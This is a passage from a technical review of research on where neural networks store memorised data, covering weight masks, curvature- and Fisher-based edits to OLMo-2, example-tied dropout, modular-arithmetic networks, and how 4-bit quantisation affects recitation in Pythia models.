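The evidence on whether memorised text is more fragile than other text is also mixed, and the results depend on what is disturbed. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the first layer's output, later layers partly restored the original attention patterns, but less well for memorised passages. They infer that specific components handle memorisation. When Stoehr and colleagues instead replaced single tokens in the prefix, the continuations of memorised paragraphs changed less on average than those of other paragraphs, although in one case replacing the word "email" shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens. Both experiments measure sensitivity to a disturbance, which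 does not identify where a text is stored.

### Masks over individual weights

A neuron in a large model has thousands of weights, so removing it can delete much more than one memory. BalancedSubnet, a removal method for language models, works with individual weights. It learns a mask, an on-or-off setting for each weight. The mask must stop the model from reproducing a list of memorised passages while keeping it working on other text. The method therefore searches all layers for weights that are necessary for reproducing those passages and used only for that.

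BalancedSubnet's developers compared it with earlier methods on small language models built to test such methods, varying the models' size, training data and training time. They report that most earlier methods were fast or effective but not both, and that BalancedSubnet did better on several measures.

The method needs a list of memorised passages. Its mask has one on-or-off setting for each of the model's weights, so it could overfit to that list. A convincing test would use memorised passages that weren't on the list, as well as altered prefixes like those of Huang and colleagues. The edit by Merullo and colleagues doesn't need a list because it uses curvature to choose what to edit, and it chooses directions in weight space rather than single weights.

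### Splitting a network that does arithmetic

It is hard to say which of a language model's weights encode the rules of English, because nobody can write those rules down completely. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used a task with a known rule. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must add them and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. They trained networks with up to 4,097 hidden neurons on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and gave wrong labels to as many as 80% of those training pairs.

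To split a trained network, they ranked its neurons by the most that each could add to any output:

strength = max|w| × φ(max|u| + max|v|)

Here u and v are the neuron's weights for the first and second number, w is its weights for the possible answers, and φ is the function it applies to its input. In most of the networks φ was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If the largest weight is 0.5 in u, 0.3 in v and 2 in w, the strength with ReLU is 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6.

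To find the generalising subset, Liu and Lu added neurons one by one, starting with the strongest, and kept the set with the best accuracy on held-out pairs with correct labels. To find the memorising subset, they started again from the weakest neuron and stopped when the added neurons could reproduce a chosen share of the wrong labels. In sufficiently wide networks, the two subsets had no neurons in common.

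The split is less clean than that suggests. Using only the generalising subset did raise test accuracy, especially with few wrong labels, but another method raised it much more. It relies on the fact that each neuron's weights form waves as the input number increases. Waves can do addition because

cos x × cos y = ½ cos(x + y) + ½ cos(x − y)

The product of a wave in the first number and a wave in the second contains a wave in their sum. If that wave completes a whole number of cycles every 113 steps, it has the same value at 150 as at 37, so it depends only on the sum's remainder after division by 113. A network that squares its inputs instead of using ReLU can compute such products exactly, and Liu and Lu found that the ReLU networks had learned nearly the same solution.

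Keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights and deleting the rest brought test accuracy close to 100%, even in networks trained with 80% wrong labels. The deleted frequencies, used on their own, mostly reproduced the wrong labels. So the networks had learned the rule, but their memorised answers hid it.

The same neurons therefore held both the rule and the memorised labels, in different patterns of weights. Filtering only the generalising subset gave much smaller gains than filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must also have held part of the rule. The lack of overlap shows only that a group of weak neurons is enough to store the wrong labels.

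In a transformer trained on the same task, Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8%, and test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, so the separation was only partial. Filtering also requires knowing that the rule consists of waves, and nobody knows of an equivalent pattern for language in general.

### Reserving neurons during training

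Liu and Lu suggest that developers may have to separate memorisation from rules while the network is still learning. Maini and colleagues had already tried this on images with example-tied dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons at each training step. Example-tied dropout keeps a fixed share of each layer's neurons always on and reserves a few others for each training picture, which are on only when the network trains on that picture. After training, Maini and colleagues switched off all the reserved neurons.

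| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced, before / after | Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures, before / after | Test accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% / 3.1% | 99.9% / 90.8% | 79.3% / 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% / 0.1% | 100% / 99.2% | 99.0% / 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% / 1.4% | 99.9% / 95.8% | 89.5% / 89.6% |

The networks now mostly gave the true labels, so they reproduced the wrong ones less often than the 10% expected from guessing. With ordinary dropout on CIFAR-10, the network still reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels, so the improvement came from tying neurons to examples.

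Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures also fell, by 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Most of the pictures the network no longer classified correctly were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled in the original dataset. Feldman's theory predicts that forgetting the unusual ones should lower accuracy on similar new pictures, but in these datasets forgetting the wrong labels raised accuracy on new pictures by at least as much. Keeping more neurons permanently active made the drop in training accuracy smaller, but the shared part of the network then memorised slightly more wrong labels.

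*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies the approach to language models, using training that steers the memory of each sequence into reserved neurons. The same reserved neurons have to be active every time a passage repeats. Otherwise, only the shared neurons are trained on every copy, and they may memorise the passage. Fuzzy duplicates make this harder because a program has to recognise them as the same passage. The reserved neurons also take up capacity that the finished model won't use, and a developer has to set them aside before training, so the method can't repair an existing model.

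### Separate or entangled?

The best evidence that memories are separable comes from image classifiers trained on random wrong labels, from information that researchers planted in chosen weights, and from training that reserves neurons for memorisation. The best evidence that memories are entangled comes from transformers trained normally on natural text, and from the arithmetic networks when divided into individual neurons.

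The type of memory may explain much of this difference. A wrong label contradicts the rule, so a network has to store something that overrides the rule. A passage of English mostly fits the patterns a model has already learned, so the model can store less and generate the rest from its general abilities. Huang and colleagues found support for this when they shuffled the tokens of their passages: the models usually memorised shorter stretches of the shuffled text than of the original. By this reasoning, a password or another random string should be easier to isolate than a paragraph from a novel.

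Entanglement also depends on how researchers divide the network. In the arithmetic networks, Liu and Lu found that the rule and the wrong labels overlapped when divided by neuron but separated almost completely when divided by frequency. Failing to find a memory in a set of neurons therefore doesn't rule out separating it another way, such as along a direction in weight space.

Most of the interventions on language models used small models. Huang and colleagues did their transplants in models with 160 million weights, and the removal tests used models with 125 million. Chen and colleagues ablated heads in models with up to 32 billion weights, but measured the effects only on recited text. All three studies used passages of at most a few hundred tokens, so their results may not apply to a model that can recite a whole book.

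## Can loss curvature separate memorised from shared structure?

Unlike Liu and Lu's frequency filter, dividing the weights by curvature doesn't require knowing what rule the network has learned. In this method, a region is a set of directions in weight space, and a memory is fragile if a small change to the weights along one of those directions destroys it.

### One example and the average

The loss on a single memorised example tends to be sharply curved, yet memorised passages rely on directions in which the average loss over many examples is unusually flat. These findings are compatible because they describe the curvature of different losses.

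Suppose a network is trained on 1,000 examples. One direction in its weight space matters only for recalling a single example, and the loss on that example has a curvature of 200 along it. Another direction matters equally for every example, and the loss on each has a curvature of 2 along it.

| | Private direction | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature on the memorised example | 200 | 2 |
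| Curvature on each of the other 999 | 0 | 2 |
| Average curvature | 0.2 | 2 |
| Rise in the memorised example's loss after a move of 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Rise in the average loss after the same move | 0.001 | 0.01 |

On the memorised example, the curvature along the private direction is 100 times that along the shared one. Averaged over all 1,000 examples, it is a tenth of that along the shared one. The shared direction has the higher average curvature once there are more than 100 examples. A move of 0.1 along the private direction could lower the probability of a memorised token from 0.90 to 0.33 while hardly changing the average loss.

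Merullo and colleagues use this reversal to look for memorised material. If each memorised example depends on its own directions, that material should lie among the directions with low average curvature.

Average curvature measures how much the data as a whole depend on a direction, which doesn't always show whether the direction holds a rule. If 40 of the 1,000 examples contain the same quotation, and each has a curvature of 200 along the same direction, the average is 8 and the quotation looks like shared structure. A general skill that matters for only five examples, with a curvature of 20 on each, has an average of 0.1, so it looks even less shared than the single memorised example.

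### Curvature around a single input

Much of the evidence that the loss curves sharply around memorised examples comes from changing the input while holding the weights fixed. This input curvature is related to curvature in the weights. If a layer multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 3, raising either number by 1% has the same effect on the product. But input curvature describes the model's behaviour around one image, so it can't identify the weights responsible.

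In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) measured input curvature in image classifiers. They moved every pixel randomly up or down by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, and recorded how much the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels changed. Each image's score is the squared change, averaged over ten random patterns and all passes through the training data.

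When Garg and colleagues gave 1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong labels, a random mislabelled picture had a higher curvature score than a random correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the figure was 90.9%. With 10% wrong labels, the figures fell to 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 84.3% on CIFAR-100.

They also compared the curvature scores with Feldman and Zhang's counterfactual memorisation scores, which had taken thousands of networks to calculate. Using a single network, they found a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are exactly proportional, but it can also be high for unrelated lists of positive numbers. It would be about 0.75 for two unrelated lists spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real scores are more skewed, which lowers that baseline, but the mislabelling experiment is still the better evidence.

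The highest scores sometimes reflected faults in the data. In a network trained on ImageNet without weight decay, 45 of the 100 images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels. Feldman and Zhang's scores had not revealed these pairs.

Garg and colleagues average curvature over all of training because curvature at the end can be misleading. On CIFAR-100, the curvature around training pictures rose until the network began to overfit, after about 20 passes, and then fell. The shape of the cross-entropy loss explains the fall. Its curvature with respect to the label's logit is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives that label. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a network that is very confident of a memorised label can have a nearly flat loss around that picture. Throughout training, the 5,000 pictures with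 the highest counterfactual scores still had higher average curvature than the training set as a whole.

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, applied the measure to diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. They trained six models on sets of between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet pictures, and two more on sets of 128 and 10,240 pictures of faces. To measure copying, they had the models generate 10,000 pictures and counted those much closer to one training picture than to any other.

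In the face models, the curvature around training pictures was already rising before copying accelerated, so the rise alone could not serve as a warning. The curvature around held-out pictures rose with it at first, and the two separated when copying began to accelerate. On ImageNet, the loss on held-out pictures kept falling while the models copied more and more, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected the problem. A developer could instead watch the gap between the two curvatures, without generating any pictures. But the relative gap on ImageNet peaked only when copying was already common, so stopping training at the peak would be too late.

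The curvature around an individual picture did not predict how often a model copied it. But Sule and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much the model's loss on a picture can change when that picture is left out of training. The limit rises with the curvature around the picture in a model trained without it, and with the squared distance to the nearest training picture. It also includes a constant that can grow with dataset size, so high curvature allows strong memorisation but doesn't imply it. When they left out ten heavily copied pictures, the curvature roughly tracked the change in loss until the models were badly overfitted.

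### Fisher information and K-FAC

To rank the directions in a weight matrix, researchers need the average curvature along each one. Merullo and colleagues approximate it with Fisher information, which measures how much a model's output probabilities change when its weights change. For a single weight, Fisher information is the squared slope of each possible answer's log-probability, averaged over the answers in proportion to their probabilities and then over examples.

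Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B a probability of 0.2, and the weight adds directly to A's logit. The slopes are 0.2 and −0.8, so the Fisher information is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

This would be the average curvature of the cross-entropy loss if each answer were correct as often as the model predicts. The calculation uses the model's own probabilities, so it needs no labels.

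A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its Fisher matrix, with an entry for every pair of them, has a trillion entries. K-FAC relies on the fact that the slope of the loss for the weight between input j and output i is gᵢ × aⱼ, where aⱼ is the incoming activation and gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. It needs only two smaller matrices:

A = average of a aᵀ

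G = average of g gᵀ

An entry of A is the average product of two incoming activations, and an entry of G is the average product of two output slopes. K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix F by the Kronecker product of the two, which multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A:

F ≈ G ⊗ A

For the layer with a million weights, A and G have a million entries each.

K-FAC treats activations and slopes as unrelated, which can lower the ranking of private directions. Suppose a direction has a squared activation of 20 and a squared slope of 10 on one example in 1,000, and both are zero on the rest. The exact average of their product is 200 / 1,000, or 0.2. K-FAC averages each separately, giving 0.02 and 0.01, and multiplies them to get 0.0002. A shared direction with a squared activation of 2 and a squared slope of 1 on every example gets 2 either way. In this idealised case, K-FAC raises the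 ratio between the shared and private directions from 10 to 10,000, which makes the private one easier to find.

### Removing low-curvature components

Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B in sequences of 512, calculated A and G for its MLP weight matrices, and found the eigenvectors of both. An eigenvector of A is a pattern of incoming activations, and its eigenvalue μ is the average squared strength of that pattern in the data. An eigenvector of G is a pattern in the layer's outputs, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the loss depends on that pattern.

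Each pair of patterns defines one component of the weight matrix W, which responds to the input pattern v and produces the output pattern u. The component's size and curvature are

size = uᵀ W v

curvature = λ × μ

The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. If G has eigenvalues 5 and 1, and A has 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 20, 5, 4 and 1, which add up to 30. Keeping 60% of the total means keeping at least 18, so the edit keeps the first component and sets the other three to zero.

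The ranking ignores a component's size, which Le Cun and colleagues' formula for deleting weights includes. This edit could therefore remove a large component with low curvature even though the loss depends on it.

Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorised text activated the low-ranked directions more strongly than other text did. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorised passages activated the bottom half of the directions 23.1% more strongly, and other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. Both kinds of text therefore activated both ends of the ranking, but to different degrees.

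They then edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model, keeping 60% of the curvature in each. One test set contained 500 training passages that the model could continue for 48 tokens. The other contained 512 famous quotations whose last eight tokens it could supply. For comparison, they trained BalancedSubnet's mask over individual weights on 500 other memorised passages. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which uses no data and ranks components by how much each contributes to the weight matrix.

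| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Unseen quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature edit (K-FAC) | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet learned from a list of passages and suppressed similar ones, but it left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit used no such list and suppressed far more of the quotations, which suggests that many memorised texts lie in the same part of the curvature ranking.

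The edit also damaged the model, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy per token, so the typical probability of the right next token fell from about 5.3% to 4.4%. Merullo and colleagues measured this on held-out text, so the edit must have removed something the model used for text it had not memorised.

On the 7B model, SVD did about as well as the curvature edit without using information about the loss, which weakens the case that curvature is what matters. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a weight matrix may be most sensitive to the input patterns that occur most, in which case both rankings would favour the same components, but they didn't test this directly. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the smaller OLMo-2 1B, where 27.7% of the quotations survived the curvature edit and 39.6% survived SVD.

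The edited 7B model retained traces of the passages. Altered prefixes of the kinds Huang and colleagues used doubled the average length of its exact matches, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

The edited model could sometimes still recite very common texts. It continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, but in the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book it inserted "London" after "Privet Drive". A text that appears in many documents should have a higher average curvature, like the quotation with 40 copies. But a few examples can't establish this, and the edited model could no longer recite the witches' chant from *Macbeth*.

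Merullo and colleagues repeated the experiment on a vision transformer, an image classifier with 86 million weights, after training it with random labels on 10% of its pictures. They edited the MLPs in its first and last layers and kept 75% of the curvature.

| Vision transformer | Unedited | Curvature edit | SVD edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels reproduced | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| True labels given to the same pictures | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
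| Accuracy on new pictures | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

A model trained without random labels reached 77.2% on new pictures, so the curvature edit recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to the random labels. Evidently the network had learned to recognise many of the mislabelled pictures correctly, but the memorised labels had overridden those answers. The separation was stronger in versions trained with more weight decay.

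### Which abilities does the edit damage?

In the language model, logical reasoning declined least and recitation most, with fact recall and arithmetic in between. Scores on individual tests could differ sharply between similar tasks.

| Accuracy of OLMo-2 7B | Unedited | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Trivia, with the source page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
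| Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Questions about less common facts (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

BalancedSubnet reduced recitation of the training passages almost as much as the curvature edit did, with far less harm to facts and arithmetic. A model can therefore lose the ability to recite particular passages and keep most of its factual recall. The curvature edit's larger losses come from how it chooses what to remove.

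Accuracy fell most on rare facts. Merullo and colleagues sorted 26 kinds of fact by how often the two things involved appear together in text. Accuracy on common kinds, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few percentage points at most, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original level. The ordering is only approximate because it came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from averaging, because a fact that matters for few texts has little effect on the average loss.

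### Why does arithmetic suffer?

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both calculated 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then wrote the final sum as 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260, but the edited one answered 220. The edit broke the final addition but left the reasoning before it intact. Accuracy on university-level mathematics questions also fell, from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy on computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

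The model may have memorised many sums. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, Goodfire's summary of its study, compares this to the way people use memorised multiplication tables. The model has enough capacity to store them. There are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, with 179 possible answers, so a complete table takes about 61,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, 17,000 of the model's 7 billion weights could hold it.

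Alternatively, exact calculation may depend on narrow directions that little other text uses. The waves in Liu and Lu's networks implement a rule that works for every pair of numbers. If a language model contained a similar mechanism, it would matter only when a text contained a sum, so its average curvature would be low even though the rule was general. Merullo and colleagues cite one study in which language models added numbers using trigonometry, and another in which the models used many separate rules of thumb.

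The edit can't distinguish between these explanations, because it removes any direction the model rarely uses on the sampled text. A better test would recalculate A and G from text containing many sums, with none repeated. If many sums share the same directions for calculation, those directions should move up the ranking and be kept by the edit, while directions for individually memorised sums should still rank low.

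### Exact Fisher information in small networks

K-FAC exaggerates the gap between private and shared directions in the idealised example, so the separation might come from the approximation. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, avoided this problem by calculating the exact Fisher matrix for each layer of ResNet-20, a small image network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 plus 500 pictures of pure noise, each with a random label, until it classified every training picture correctly. They then kept only the k directions with the highest Fisher information in one layer.

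In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on both training and new CIFAR-10 pictures, while accuracy on the noise pictures stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on all three groups rose together as k increased, so no value of k separated them. Bernstein and colleagues infer that the network's representations of the noise and the real pictures had merged by that layer.

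They measured how widely the pictures share each direction with a participation ratio. If cᵢ is picture i's contribution to the Fisher information along a direction, and there are n pictures, then

participation = (sum of cᵢ)² / (n × sum of cᵢ²)

With 1,000 examples, a direction that matters equally for all of them has a ratio of 1, and one that matters for only one has a ratio of 0.001. In the first layer, the ratio fell about tenfold from the top directions, where real pictures dominated, to the bottom ones, where noise pictures did. With about 50,000 pictures, the ratio would differ about 50,000-fold between a direction shared by all of them and one private to a single picture. So the bottom directions are probably less widely shared than the top ones, but not private to single pictures.

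In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues used only real pictures and gave 10% of them wrong labels. This time, the mislabelled pictures contributed the same share to directions throughout the first layer's ranking. This makes sense because a frog labelled "ship" still has the shapes and colours of a frog, and the network processes it with many of the features it uses for other frogs.

The separation depended on which pictures went into the Fisher information calculation. In the third-to-last layer, the top directions separated the rule from the wrong labels better when the calculation included only correctly labelled pictures. When all the layers were analysed together, the separation broke down if the calculation included the mislabelled pictures. The calculation ignores the training labels, but the network's predictions for the mislabelled pictures depend on what it has memorised.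 With a tenth of the data mislabelled, the directions used for memorisation no longer look rare.

Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers to learn from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained inputs and answers that followed a hidden formula, and the model had to apply that formula to a new input. Early in training, the models learned to infer formulas they hadn't seen before. They later memorised the limited set of formulas in their training data and got worse at new ones. Keeping only the top Fisher directions in the MLP of the second of three blocks restored about half of this lost ability and made the models worse on the memorised formulas. The same edit to any other layer made them worse on both new and memorised formulas.

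Removing low-ranked directions can also destroy useful information, and a linear model in the same study shows when. Its inputs contain r informative numbers and d random ones, which act as a barcode for each example. Some training labels are wrong. With n examples, the model finds chance correlations between the barcodes and the wrong labels and uses them to fit those labels. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

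V × d / (n − r − d − 1)

where V is the variance of the label noise. With 10 informative numbers, 100 barcode numbers and 1,000 examples, the error falls by 11% of V. With 10,000 examples it falls by only 1%, because chance correlations are weaker in larger datasets.

This calculation assumes that the editor can tell the barcode from the informative numbers. Each barcode number has a variance of 1, and an informative number stands out in the data only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d / (n − r)), which is 1.32 with 1,000 examples. A weaker one mixes with the barcode, so deleting low-ranked directions removes some of it too. Deleting some directions then helps only when many labels are wrong. The vision transformer had random labels on a tenth of its training pictures, so its improvement doesn't imply that the same edit would help a model trained on clean data.

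### Choosing the layers, the data and the target

The curvature edit calculates its ranking without a list of passages, but Merullo and colleagues still needed known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit and how much curvature to keep. They hope a better understanding of the method will make this unnecessary.

The results so far give little guidance on which layers to choose. Late layers worked best in OLMo-2 7B, the first and last layers in the vision transformer, and the middle MLP in the small transformers, while the last layer of ResNet-20 gave no separation. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed Pythia models through training and found that the lower layers were the most involved in memorising and forgetting. This needn't contradict the OLMo-2 result, because editing late layers,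 like ablating them, may only interrupt the recitation of memorised text.

A developer must also choose the text from which to calculate the curvature. A model for accountants and a model for poets could start from the same weights but need different samples, because accountants use arithmetic far more often. Calculating the Fisher information from clean data gave better results in ResNet-20, but that required knowing which labels were wrong. Nobody has a comparable way to identify every memorised passage in a large text collection.

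The edit removes a whole part of the ranking, so it can't delete one chosen passage and keep another. Bernstein and colleagues tried to target single pictures by calculating each one's Fisher information and removing its top directions. Mislabelled pictures lost their memorised labels more readily than correctly labelled ones did, and other pictures were hardly affected. But removing nine directions for a single noise picture lowered average accuracy on all noise pictures from 100% to 75.6%. Different noise pictures must therefore have shared some of the weights that stored them, rather than each having its own separate direction.

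*CurvDelta* (2026) uses K-FAC curvature estimates to find directions that matter little for the abilities a developer wants to keep, and confines further training to those directions. This lets the developer train the model to forget chosen texts with less risk to everything else. On two standard tests of forgetting, the method balanced forgetting and retention better than the methods it was compared with. If other memories lie in the same low-curvature directions, however, the training could disturb them too.

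## Is memorised content lost first when weights lose precision?

Developers usually round a language model's weights before releasing it, because at 4 bits per weight the model needs a quarter of the memory it needs at 16. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly. If reciting memorised text depends on precise weight values and general skills don't, a rounded model should lose its recitations first. In the tests so far, recited passages and rare facts have mostly suffered more than common knowledge, but some changes harm general abilities at least as much. Here, "precision" means numerical precision, except in the term "loss precision", and "fragile" means easily disrupted by changes to the weights (or to the activations, which one study rounds instead).

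### Why a flat minimum has a short description

The link between precision and memorisation goes back to the minimum description length principle. Suppose someone wants to send the labels of a dataset to a colleague who already has the pictures. She can send a network's weights, followed by a correction for every picture the network gets wrong. Under the principle, the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. A rule shortens the message because a few bits in the weights replace corrections for many pictures. Memorising a random label removes one correction but adds about as many bits to the weights, so the message gets no shorter.

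*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces the application to flatness to Hinton and van Camp in 1993 and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. Their argument was that flat minima need fewer bits, because a weight with curvature h can move by √(2E/h) before the loss rises by E. A weight that lies somewhere between −1 and 1 therefore needs about

bits ≈ ½ × log₂(h / 2E)

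With E = 0.00005, a weight with curvature 1,000 needs 11.6 bits, one with curvature 1 needs 6.6, and one with curvature 0.001 needs 1.7. A weight with curvature below about 0.0001 needs essentially none, because almost any value will do.

This argument is about the network's total information, so it can't identify which sharp directions hold a memory.

### Rescaling a layer

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* challenges the argument by constructing networks that compute exactly the same function at arbitrarily sharper minima. The construction uses the fact that multiplying a ReLU's input by ten multiplies its output by ten. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by ten and dividing those in the next by ten therefore leaves the network's answers unchanged. If the curvature was 1 for the weights in both layers, it becomes 0.01 in the first and 100 in the second, so the minimum looks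 much sharper even though the network has memorised exactly what it had before.

One reply is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies the flatness measure by the squared norm of the weights. In the example, a weight of 0.5 with curvature 1 becomes a weight of 0.05 with curvature 100, and the product of curvature and squared weight is 0.25 both times. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves that its measure also stays the same when each neuron of the measured layer has all its incoming weights multiplied by a factor of its own. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* still describes the general problem as unsolved, since rescaling neuron by neuron can change the measures in use.

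This objection mostly doesn't apply to rounding tests. A typical quantiser spaces its levels according to the range of the weights it rounds. If someone makes a layer's weights ten times larger, the spacing becomes ten times wider and the curvature a hundred times smaller, so rounding does the same damage.

The protection works only when all the weights that share a set of levels grow together. Suppose one weight is 10 and the rest lie between −1 and 1. A 4-bit quantiser with 15 evenly spaced levels from −10 to 10 has steps of 1.43, so it rounds every weight between −0.71 and 0.71 to zero. To limit this problem, many quantisers divide a matrix into small groups of weights and give each group its own levels.

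### How much damage should rounding do?

With b bits, a quantiser can place 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels between −1 and 1, which leaves 2ᵇ − 1 steps. If Δ is the width of a step, the rounding error lies anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and its mean square is Δ²/12. Putting this into the curvature formula gives

expected rise in loss ≈ ½ × h × Δ² / 12

| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between −1 and 1 | 255 | 15 |
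| Width of a step | 0.0078 | 0.133 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0000051 | 0.0015 |
| Expected rise in loss at curvature 1 | 0.0000026 | 0.00074 |
| Expected rise in loss at curvature 1,000 | 0.0026 | 0.74 |

The 4-bit steps are 17 times as wide as the 8-bit steps, so the mean squared error is 17², or 289, times as large. If a memorised token has a probability of 0.98, the 8-bit rise in loss of 0.0026 has no visible effect. The 4-bit rise of 0.74 lowers the probability to 0.47, and another token may then become the most likely. We therefore expect almost no forgetting at 8 bits and sudden forgetting at 4, concentrated in whatever depends on sharp directions.

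*Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions* (Tamamori, 2026) extends the formula to a whole network by replacing h with the sum of the curvatures of all the weights. This assumes that the rounding errors of different weights are uncorrelated and small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. In the small memory network Tamamori tested, damage grew as (Δ²)^0.80, a little more slowly than the formula predicts.

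### Recitation after rounding

In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) tested the prediction on Pythia models, for which researchers have published lists of memorised passages. Each model received the first 32 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 32 exactly, using greedy decoding. Sasi also measured perplexity on ordinary text at every precision, to distinguish a model that had lost a passage from one that no longer worked. The 4-bit results below use NF4, a format whose 16 levels are spaced for weights with a bell-shaped distribution.

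| Model | Precision | Passages recited | Share of original recitation rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 bits | 75.6% | – | 12.27 |
| | 8 bits | 73.4% | 97% | 12.48 |
| | 4 bits | 29.4% | 39% | 17.33 |
| Pythia 410M | 32 bits | 83.4% | – | 8.88 |
| | 8 bits | 81.0% | 97% | 8.98 |
| | 4 bits | 22.8% | 27% | 15.35 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 bits | 83.0% | – | 7.58 |
| | 8 bits | 82.6% | 99.5% | 7.60 |
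| | 4 bits | 59.6% | 72% | 7.90 |

As the arithmetic suggests, recitation barely changed at 8 bits but fell sharply at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the 1B model's recitation rate fell by 28%, while its perplexity rose by only 4%. The drop doesn't depend on the NF4 format, because Sasi's independently written plain rounding method reduced recitation even more in both models for which its results are reported.

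Sasi compares the two kinds of damage by dividing the logarithm of the share of recitations kept by the logarithm of the share of capability kept. The share of capability kept is the old perplexity divided by the new. For the 1B model at 4 bits, the ratio is log 0.718 / log 0.959, or about 8. Sasi takes any ratio above 1 to mean that memorisation decays faster than capability.

But 1 isn't the right baseline for this ratio, because perplexity averages over tokens while an exact match needs 32 correct tokens in a row. Suppose rounding raised the loss by the same small amount on every token. The log-probability of a 32-token passage would fall by 32 times that amount, so the ratio would be 32 even though memorised text was no more fragile. Greedy decoding can still pick the same token after a small drop in its probability, so 32 isn't the right baseline for this experiment either. A fairer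 comparison would check how often the rounded model still produces the original model's 32-token continuations of ordinary text. Until someone runs that comparison, the fall in recitation is consistent with memorised text being more fragile but doesn't establish it.

The practical finding, that developers can't rely on rounding to 4 bits to remove private or copyrighted text, is better supported, since most of the 1B model's recitations survived it. Sasi also argues that larger models keep more of what they have memorised, but the shares kept at 4 bits didn't rise steadily with size: they were 39%, 27% and 72%. The 27% came from the 410M model, which rounding damaged most, raising its perplexity by 73%. Three sizes from one family, all far smaller than today's commercial models, can't establish a trend.

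Sasi cites a 2024 study in which quantisation restored some of the content that models had been trained to forget. This is probably because such training changes weights only slightly. If it shifts a weight from 0.35 to 0.38, a 4-bit quantiser with levels 0.133 apart, starting at −1, rounds both values to 0.333 and undoes the change.

A 4-bit model could have room for everything it memorised, since the estimated capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight would just fit into 4 bits. The losses come from rounding weights that training had set without regard to the coarser 4-bit levels.

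### Rare facts go first

Facts give clearer evidence than recitations because a test can score common and rare facts in the same way. An early hint came from pruning, which deletes weights entirely. Around 2019, Hooker and colleagues found that pruning image classifiers caused most of its errors on a small set of unusual pictures, while average accuracy barely changed.

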